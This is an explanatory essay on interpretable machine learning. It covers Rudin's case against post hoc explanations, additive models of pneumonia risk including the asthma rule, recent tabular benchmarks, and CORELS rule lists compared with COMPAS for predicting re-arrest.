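# Interpretable Model Classes: What They Explain, What They Cost, and Why Their Reasoning Can Still Seem Foreign

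## Interpretable model classes and the reasons given for using them

Interpretable machine learning deals with models that a person can read. An interpretable model class is a family of models restricted to a readable form, such as a few if-then rules, a sum of separate terms, or a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass. Developers more often train whatever model predicts best, frequently a large neural network that nobody can follow, and then use a second method to explain it. Some researchers think developers should instead use readable models from the start, at least for decisions that affect people's health, money or liberty.

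### Training, model classes and explanations after the fact

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as the facts on a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. In supervised learning, which is behind most automated decisions, a training algorithm uses many past inputs paired with their correct outputs to produce a function that predicts the output for new inputs. A neural network passes signals through layers of simple units, and training changes the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the developers know how every unit works and which algorithm set the weights, but still cannot say why the network does what it does.

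In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) write *f* for the real relation between inputs and outputs. The developer fixes a set *H* of candidate functions, called the model class, and training selects from *H* one function *h\** that approximates *f*. If *H* holds every function that some large network can represent, *h\** could be almost any function. A decision tree is a much simpler kind of model, a flowchart of tests in which each leaf is a prediction at the end of a path. If the developer restricts *H* to decision trees with at most eight leaves, *h\** will be one of those trees, whatever the data look like.

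So restricting the class is a choice about *H*, made before training. A post hoc explanation comes after training. A method *E* takes the finished *h\** and produces a simpler description of it, *g\** = *E*(*h\**), but the black box *h\** still makes the decisions. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear equation to the black box's outputs near one case, and the equation indicates which features of that case counted most.

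Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two approaches by whether the model uses the readable parts to compute its output. If it does, changing those parts changes the output, and the interpretability is intrinsic. Moving a threshold in a decision tree changes some decisions, whereas altering a coefficient in LIME's equation doesn't change the network's output.

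### Three senses of transparency

"Interpretable" can mean several properties, and a model can have one without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with four or more missed payments, refuse anyone with one recent missed payment and less than a year of credit history, and accept everyone else. A clerk can apply that model with a pencil. Lipton distinguishes two ways that size can make a model hard to simulate. The whole model may be too large to take in, or a single prediction may need too many steps. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves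 is too large to take in at once, but each prediction needs only ten tests. No type of model is therefore always simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a sufficiently deep tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, could have five hundred weights and still be decomposable, even though nobody would calculate its output by hand. However, Lipton warns against interpreting the parts too readily, because the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

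Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. For deep networks nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. (Usage has drifted: *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same phrase to the openness of the calculation from input to output.)

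Getting more of one kind of transparency can mean giving up another. Linear models have the training guarantees, but to compete with neural networks they often need inputs so heavily engineered that the inputs mean little to a reader. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites a case in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, only by giving up decomposability, a loss that a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

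### Rudin's argument

Most later writers respond to the argument for restricting the model class made by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, limits the claim to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting models.

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand or kept secret by its owner. In this field, an explanation usually means a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the black box, and one could discard the original and use the readable version. An explanation that people need alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation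 is wrong about the other 10%, and a person with a single case may have no way of knowing which group it belongs to. Rudin concludes that this person cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot use it as a reason to trust the black box.

An explanation model can agree with the original model's predictions and still be unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs and correctly predicts what happens when that computation changes. Rudin considers a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Both inputs correlate with race in her datasets, so an explanation model could reproduce the program's predictions fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest for black people. That rule would be a false account of how the program reached its predictions.

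Other explanations leave out so much that they are useless. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most affect a classifier's output, but it does not show how the classifier uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

An interpretable model avoids these problems because the rules a person reads are the same rules that produce its output. There is no separate explanatory model that could differ from them.

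Many researchers assume that accuracy falls as interpretability rises. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still present the relation this way, though they allow that simple models compete well on simple problems. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. On structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, she sees little difference in accuracy between complicated methods and simple ones. She also expects that when many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon set), an interpretable one will often be among them. Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the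 data came from, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

She therefore proposes a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

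Rudin defines interpretability differently for each field, through constraints on a model's form that make it useful to someone in that field or consistent with what people there already know. For tables of data the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Monotonicity requires the output to move in one direction as an input rises; a lender might insist that extra missed payments never improve a score. Additivity makes the score a sum of terms that a reader can inspect separately. Other constraints encode causal knowledge or physical law. Limiting the number of pixels would make no sense for photographs, so there she starts from how experts justify a visual judgement, by pointing to parts of the image and explaining why they matter.

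Models with these constraints take more effort to build, even when they are no less accurate. Finding the best one is often computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to choose the constraints and construct the features. Rudin thinks this effort is small compared with the harm that a flawed model does in a courtroom or a hospital.

### Where critics press

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. If a lender tells an applicant that the same application with $1,000 less debt would have succeeded, that statement can be exactly true of a black box without copying it. Sokol and Vogt (2023) make this point in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, where they call such counterfactual explanations truthful but partial. Rudin objects instead that counterfactuals are insufficient,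 because several changes might reverse the decision and the lender does not know which would be easiest for this applicant.

Philosophers have argued that an explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong. Fleisher compares post hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which are deliberately inaccurate but still help people understand their targets. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly replies to Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. This seems right for an engineer who wants a general understanding of how a network behaves, but it helps a defendant much less. A physicist usually knows where an idealisation fails, whereas a defendant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about his own case.

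There is also some contrary evidence on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared three predictors by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box reached 0.917, and an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900. A predictor built from SHAP explanations of the black box, which divide each output among the inputs, reached 0.895. The researchers think this leans against Rudin, since one could keep the more accurate black box and lose little of the information. But they concede that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons, and faithfulness was Rudin's main worry. The results do show that the additive model was modestly less accurate than the black box on these data.

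Another of Sokol and Vogt's objections applies to interpretable models themselves. Calling a model transparent presupposes an observer with the right knowledge. Someone who understands how decision trees work and knows the subject can grasp a small tree whole. A larger tree is still transparent, because every test can still be read, but past some size nobody can comprehend it. Small trees can mislead too. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues that asked people to name the most important feature in a drawing of a tree. They tended to pick the one at the root, which is not necessarily correct.

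*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that even in a large tree, the path from root to leaf can explain a single prediction if the tree has modest depth. Rudin allows something similar for long sets of refusal rules, since an applicant needs to see only one rule that applied to her. A program could extract that rule after training, so the explanation would be literally post hoc, but it would still be truthful because the rule comes from the model itself. Sokol and Vogt therefore care more about where an explanation gets its information than about when someone produces it.

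They do not reject Rudin's programme, and they still think constraints on model form suit high-stakes fields best. But they add that a model can satisfy every such constraint and still be unintelligible to the patient or the defendant, because the constraints are meant for readers who are engineers and domain experts.

### Four separate questions

These disputes run together four questions about an interpretable model, and an answer to one is poor evidence about the rest.

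Claims about performance are the easiest to settle, by comparing the restricted model with the best unrestricted model on the same task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly states that the accuracy claim for interpretable models "must be tested, not assumed".

Faithfulness is harder, and a designer's intentions do not guarantee it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. One test, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs.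 Another is to erase the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness.

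Testing whether an explanation is useful to people requires experiments on people, but a good result does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, the large tree is perfectly faithful but useless to anyone who tries to read it whole.

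Familiarity is whether a model's visible reasoning matches the concepts and steps its users would expect. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier might learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it would be accurate even on images held back from training. This rule is about as simulatable as a model can be, but it is an unfamiliar way to recognise a basketball and would mislabel an orange. Unfamiliar reasoning need not be bad, though. Oh and Jin point out that a model can predict a phenomenon reliably without working the way the phenomenon does, and a faithful explanation will then describe the model's own method, even if it looks odd to a specialist.

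Explainability and alignment have different requirements. A person affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, wants reasons. Lipton suggests that a useful explanation must rest on claims the person could show to be false, and must come with some way to contest them and change the decision. For example, the applicant could point out that a missed payment in the bank's records never happened. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it, so an overseer wants to check what the system pursues, including in situations nobody has tried yet, and to correct it where it pursues the wrong thing. A true reason for one refusal may satisfy the applicant but give the overseer almost no help with this. The overseer might need a complete description of the system's internal goals, which would be no use to the applicant if only a specialist could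 follow it.

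## An additive model of pneumonia risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use such predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer than a hospital stay. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the researchers had not used their most accurate model, and fitted a readable model to some of the same records.

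### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. On a second set their AUC was about 0.02 higher. The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

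The pattern in the records was real, although doctors would expect asthma to raise the risk. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers inferred that neural networks trained on the same records must have learned this rule too, although nobody had found it inside them. They could have repaired this one fault by, say, removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they had no good way to find out what other faults the networks had. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive intensive treatment for pneumonia, and a network might then have learned to recommend sending them home. So the researchers went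 ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it stored this in a single weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

Even if the researchers had corrected the problem that the rules revealed, the networks might still have been unsafe to use. They were more accurate than the rules, so they had presumably learned patterns that the rules missed, and some of those could have been dangerous. Caruana (2017) later argued more generally in a talk that nobody should use a model on patients until an expert can understand and edit it, even if it has an AUC of 0.95 on test data.

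### A sum of curves

Logistic regression gives each input a straight-line effect. That suits body temperature badly, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line with a curve, and the version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for selected pairs of inputs:

log-odds = *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

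Here *x*ⱼ is the patient's value for input *j*, such as age, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for that input. The log-odds of a risk *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a 50% risk is 0 and a 10% risk is about −2.2. Log-odds of *s* correspond to a risk of *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so *b* reflects the overall death rate, and a term above zero means more risk than usual.

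The pair terms *f*ⱼₖ cover cases where the effect of one input depends on another. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer the youngest are at the highest risk. An age curve plus a fixed addition for cancer could not represent this pattern, so the model uses a pair term, which can be shown as a heat map with age on one axis and cancer on the other.

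A person can do the sum by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is −2.2, a patient's age adds 0.8, her breathing rate adds 0.5 and her asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 23%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total is −0.9 and the risk is about 29%. If the doctor thinks asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and changes the term to +0.3, the total is −0.6 and the risk is about 35%.

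The doctor can predict the effect of such an edit. Removing a term of −0.3 multiplies the predicted odds of dying by e^0.3, or about 1.35, for every asthmatic patient, whatever their age or blood pressure, provided asthma is not also in a pair term. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) defines intelligibility as a user's ability to predict how a change in one input changes the output, and to modify that response reliably. This is a weaker requirement than simulatability, since a user can predict the effect of a change without being able to calculate the whole output.

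### Fitting and reading the curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a common version of these models. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors using only one input, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through all of them many times. Each input's final curve is the sum of these additions and has steps in it.

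For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees in a similar way. They built the single-input curves first, then ranked every pair of inputs by how well it accounted for the remaining errors. The 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, and the researchers kept ten of them, for a total of 56 terms. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. They drew wide error bars where the 100 versions of a curve differed.

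The asthma term was negative, as it had been twenty years earlier. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers thought both of these terms needed investigation and probably repair. Nobody in the 1990s study had noticed either one.

Other oddities came from how hospitals recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered those rates normal and recorded them as zero, the value entered for 91% of patients.

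A second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full. But each term adds a definite amount to a patient's score, so a program can sort the terms by how much they raise that patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, most of the top terms were counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. In Lipton's vocabulary, this model is decomposable but not simulatable.

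### Accuracy in the original study

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The readmission data had 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The table gives the AUC for each method. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees, and people cannot follow the result.

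| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table has no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 on 4,352 patients is weak evidence that one model is better. The results suggest that the additive model lost no noticeable accuracy on either task. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

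Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous input into ranges, such as ten age ranges from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Two hospital datasets are a narrow basis for a general claim about accuracy. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, picked by hand from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks. It rates the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A 400-point lead means one model should beat another on about ten datasets out of eleven.

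After tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, scored 1,532. With a gap of 240 points, LightGBM should win about 80% of the time. EBM still scored higher than random forests (1,201) and much higher than linear models (919), though it had a slight advantage because the one-hour time limit did not stop its training. A tuned EBM that did not combine different settings, which is closer to something a person could read, scored 1,236.

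*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, includes a leaderboard with 99 entries for the same 51 datasets. Elo depends on which opponents take part, so these ratings are not comparable with those from 2025. The last column below better shows the size of the differences in error. It gives the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's, averaged over the datasets.

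| Model | Elo | Average distance from the best error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

EBM does slightly worse than boosted trees on most datasets. Consistent with this, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found nearly equal average AUCs on 24 real datasets, with 0.909 for LightGBM and about 0.908 for both EBM and XGBoost.

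The gap is larger with tabular foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular. These are neural networks trained on many tables that can then make predictions on a new table without further training. Based on these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98% of datasets. Rudin's statement that complicated and simple methods differ little on structured data was fair for boosted trees, but it is harder to defend for the models of 2026. It could still be true of a particular hospital's data, and her proposed policy only requires comparing models on the task at hand.

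*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to interactions among many inputs, which reduce the accuracy of additive models when they dominate. For example, a drug might be dangerous only to old patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug, and no sum of single and paired terms represents that exactly. The size of the loss depends on the data. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran EBM with and without pair terms on six datasets. The pair terms cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4 on a bicycle-hire dataset, but raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831 on a diabetes dataset.

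Additive models may do better when new cases lie outside the range of the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves. It ranked 11th of 29 on regression tasks (predicting a number) and 7th of 32 on classification tasks. They then used a search algorithm to cut a region out of each dataset, trained on everything outside it and tested inside it. Across 22 datasets, their model's R², the share of variation it predicts, fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's. Its R² fell less on 18 of the 22, though two datasets account for more than half of the total difference.

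This encouraging result has little bearing on the asthma case. Dimitriadis and colleagues changed only which inputs appeared and kept the relation between inputs and outputs the same. Sending asthmatics home would change that relation, because patients with the same records would get different care than before.

### Several sets of curves for the same predictions

If two inputs are correlated, the data may not determine how to divide an effect between them. Suppose that in a hospital's records, the patients with asthma are exactly those who use an inhaler. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two terms. The asthma and inhaler terms could be −0.3 and 0, −0.15 and −0.15, or +0.2 and −0.5, and each patient's score would be the same in all three cases.

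A doctor who reads only the asthma curve would object to the first model and approve of the third. Editing the curve causes a worse problem, because the same edit has a different result in each model. If the doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the combined effect becomes 0 in the first model, −0.15 in the second and −0.5 in the third, so the third model predicts a lower risk for asthmatics than it did before the edit.

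Real inputs overlap less neatly, so the alternatives fit slightly differently, but many can still belong to the same Rashomon set. The pneumonia data had separate inputs for asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model will change the curves for correlated inputs. A developer who deletes asthma from the data and retrains may find the same effect under wheezing. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids that shift, but leaves in place any part of the effect that the other terms already carry.

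The curves can also be too irregular to check. Koike argues that EBM's pair terms have so many local bumps that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is known in the field. His alternative forces every pair term to be a single smooth hill or valley. It is roughly as accurate as additive models without pair terms, but on the bicycle data its error was 66.0, against 49.4 for EBM with pair terms. Smoothness doesn't fully solve the problem, since Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their own smooth curves rose and fell sharply where there were no data.

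### When a curve looks wrong

People who read a risk curve tend to come up with a cause for its shape. In the pneumonia model, risk drops for patients over 100. Weld suggests that doctors might treat patients more aggressively once they reach that age. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real, since the data contain very few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to fit a flat line. In either case, the curve accurately shows how the model uses age, but it is not evidence of why patients die.

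The asthma curve raises a different problem, because the association it shows was real. The model estimated the risk of death for patients who received the usual care, but the doctors needed to know the risk for patients who were sent home. These risks are far apart for asthmatics, so a curve that is right about their risk under usual care is badly misleading about their risk at home.

A surprising curve can also be correct. In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and see hospital staff once or twice a week, so they receive regular care without being admitted. A clinician who takes frequent visits as a sign of serious illness might mistakenly want to redraw the curve upwards. As with asthma, care explains the low risk, but the dialysis patients will go on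 receiving it, whereas an admission rule based on the pneumonia model would take intensive care away from the asthmatics.

Before editing a term, one has to ask what produced the pattern and whether it will persist once the model is in use. Some checks are fairly easy. Counting the patients behind each part of a curve shows whether there is anything to explain, and looking at how staff recorded the data explained the heart-rate curve. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether a second oddity in the age curve, a jump in risk at 86, reappears. Weld proposes adding the missing information, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. If the asthma term turned positive after retraining, that would support the explanation that treatment had lowered asthma patients' risk.

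Doctors cannot settle the question by measuring accuracy on test data. The asthmatics in the test set went to intensive care, like those in the training set, so the original term should predict their deaths better than a corrected one, and a good correction may well lower the model's accuracy. An experiment that withheld care from some patients would give a direct answer but would usually be unethical. Doctors have to rely on what they know from outside the data, including how hospitals treat people with asthma.

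This method finds only errors that surprise someone. Very low blood pressure raises the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect. But hospitals presumably treat those patients intensively too, so the term may understate the danger to an untreated patient. The curve would still slope in the right direction, and a doctor reviewing all 56 terms would have no reason to question it.

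## Short rule lists for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It is much smaller than a pneumonia model with 56 terms, which even an expert needs time to check. Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

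### COMPAS and the three rules

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turns a defendant's answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Some questions are about other people, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how many friends take drugs. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had been used to assess over a million offenders since 1998.

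COMPAS is a black box because Equivant, the company that owns it, keeps the formula secret. Experts designed it by hand, and judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the formula if Equivant published it. The secrecy matters in court because the score ignores how serious the current charge is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also make mistakes likely. If staff enter 137 answers by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 75% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated score.

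The rule list comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested on records from Broward County, Florida. The first rule that fits the defendant decides the prediction:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
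3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The last line is a default and does not count as a rule. (Rudin's paper prints a version whose second rule covers ages 21 to 23.)

Suppose a defendant is a 24-year-old man with three prior offences. He is too old for the first two rules, and the third requires more than three prior offences, so the list predicts no re-arrest. With one more prior offence, it would predict re-arrest. A judge can work this out in a few seconds and see that the list doesn't use the current charge.

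### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS starts from yes-or-no facts about each defendant, such as "male" or "aged 18 to 20". It combines them, at most two at a time, into about 122 possible conditions. A rule list *d* is an ordered selection of *K* of these conditions, each with a prediction attached, and CORELS looks for the list that minimises

*R*(*d*) = (share of training cases that *d* gets wrong) + λ*K*

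The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005 for these records, so an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, which means correctly classifying about 31 more of the 6,200 people in each training set.

There are about 25 billion ways to pick and order five conditions out of 122. CORELS avoids scoring most of them by a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. Since the first matching rule decides, rules added later cannot change the prediction for anyone whom an earlier rule has already caught. If the first two rules misclassify some of the people they catch, every list that begins with those two rules makes the same mistakes. The score of any such list is therefore at least

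*b* = (share of training cases that the first *K* rules catch and get wrong) + λ*K*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best complete list so far scores 0.350, and that a pair of opening rules already gets 34.2% of all cases wrong. Then *b* = 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352. No list that starts with this pair can beat 0.350, so CORELS discards all such lists without examining them. If the pair got only 33.7% wrong, *b* would be 0.347. CORELS would still score the two-rule list, but it could discard every longer list that starts with the pair, because a third rule would raise the minimum to 0.352.

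Other proofs shrink the search further. If two openings use the same conditions in a different order, CORELS needs to keep only the more accurate one. If several defendants have identical recorded facts but different outcomes, any list must give them all the same prediction and be wrong about some of them. CORELS can add these unavoidable mistakes to *b*. This last step mattered most on the Broward records, where the search took about a minute with it, but without it ran for over two hours and then ran out of memory.

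CORELS certifies the best list it has found as optimal once it has examined or ruled out all the others. It usually found that list in about a second and spent the rest of the minute proving that no list was better. Angelino and colleagues estimate that trying every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years.

The certificate applies only to the training data, the conditions supplied and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new defendants or rule out other lists that score almost as well. But it does help with the dispute about how much accuracy readable models give up. Older programs such as CART and C4.5 build a decision tree greedily, choosing one test at a time. If a greedy tree does badly, nobody knows whether all small trees would do badly or the program missed a good one. Rudin warns that such programs may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

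The same approach extends to decision trees. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which every test has a leaf on one side. An optimal sparse tree can branch on both sides, and the penalty becomes λ times the number of leaves. Mistakes in the leaves the algorithm has already settled give a lower bound, as the opening rules do in CORELS. The best way to divide a group of people depends only on who is in the group, so an algorithm can solve that subproblem once and reuse the answer wherever the same group turns up. The search is still harder, because there are far more trees than lists of the same depth. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that rule lists are in one sense the richer class. If each rule can combine *k* tests, a list can represent any tree of depth *k*, although it may need many rules.

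### Accuracy on the Broward County records

The records, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained and published, cover 7,214 people whom Broward County scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing data. They split these into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest.

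Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used the same data to fit one logistic regression to seven facts about each defendant and another to just two, age and number of previous convictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the comparison with their own logistic regression on 1,000 of the defendants.

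| Study | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | Three or four rules | 66.5% |
| | COMPAS | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | Logistic regression, seven facts | 66.6% |
| | Logistic regression, two facts | Level with COMPAS or slightly above |
| | COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Logistic regression, five facts | 68% |
| | COMPAS | 65% |

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives Dressel and Farid's two percentages and describes the two-fact model as almost identical to COMPAS. Chicago Booth describes the model as slightly better.

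The rule list's half-point lead is too small to be meaningful. The list's accuracy varied across the ten test sets with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about what chance alone would produce in groups of 690 people. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other algorithms, including random forests, and found no significant differences. None of these models predicts re-arrest well. About 48% of the defendants were re-arrested, so predicting "no re-arrest" every time would be right 52% of the time, while the best models are right about two-thirds of the time.

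Accuracy at a single cut-off is also a crude measure. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, points out that courts use risk scores as probabilities and may want different cut-offs for different decisions. In Lin and colleagues' Broward sample, only 11% of people were re-arrested for a violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be was 89% accurate. COMPAS was also 89% accurate. In two datasets from other states, they gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it ranked offenders by risk better.

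So the rule list matches COMPAS as a yes-or-no predictor, but it cannot rank the people within each of its two groups. A probation office with few places on a supervision programme needs that ranking. This is not an argument for black boxes, because the logistic regression that benefited from the extra facts is also a readable model.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin has an explanation for ties like this one, and it would make them common. Let *F* be a class of models wide enough to include both black boxes and simple rules, let *L*(*f*) be the error of model *f*, and let ε be a small margin. The Rashomon set is

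{ *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ min *L*(*g*) + ε }, with the minimum taken over all *g* in *F*

If the best model errs on 33% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model that errs on at most 34% is in the set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

Her argument starts from the fact that, with finite data, we often cannot tell the best model from many others that make different predictions. She sees a sign of this in random forests, neural networks and other methods, which often reach similar accuracy on the same data while computing quite different functions. If the set of models with close to the best accuracy is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simpler model approximates well. The simpler model will then have nearly the same error, so it probably belongs to the set too.

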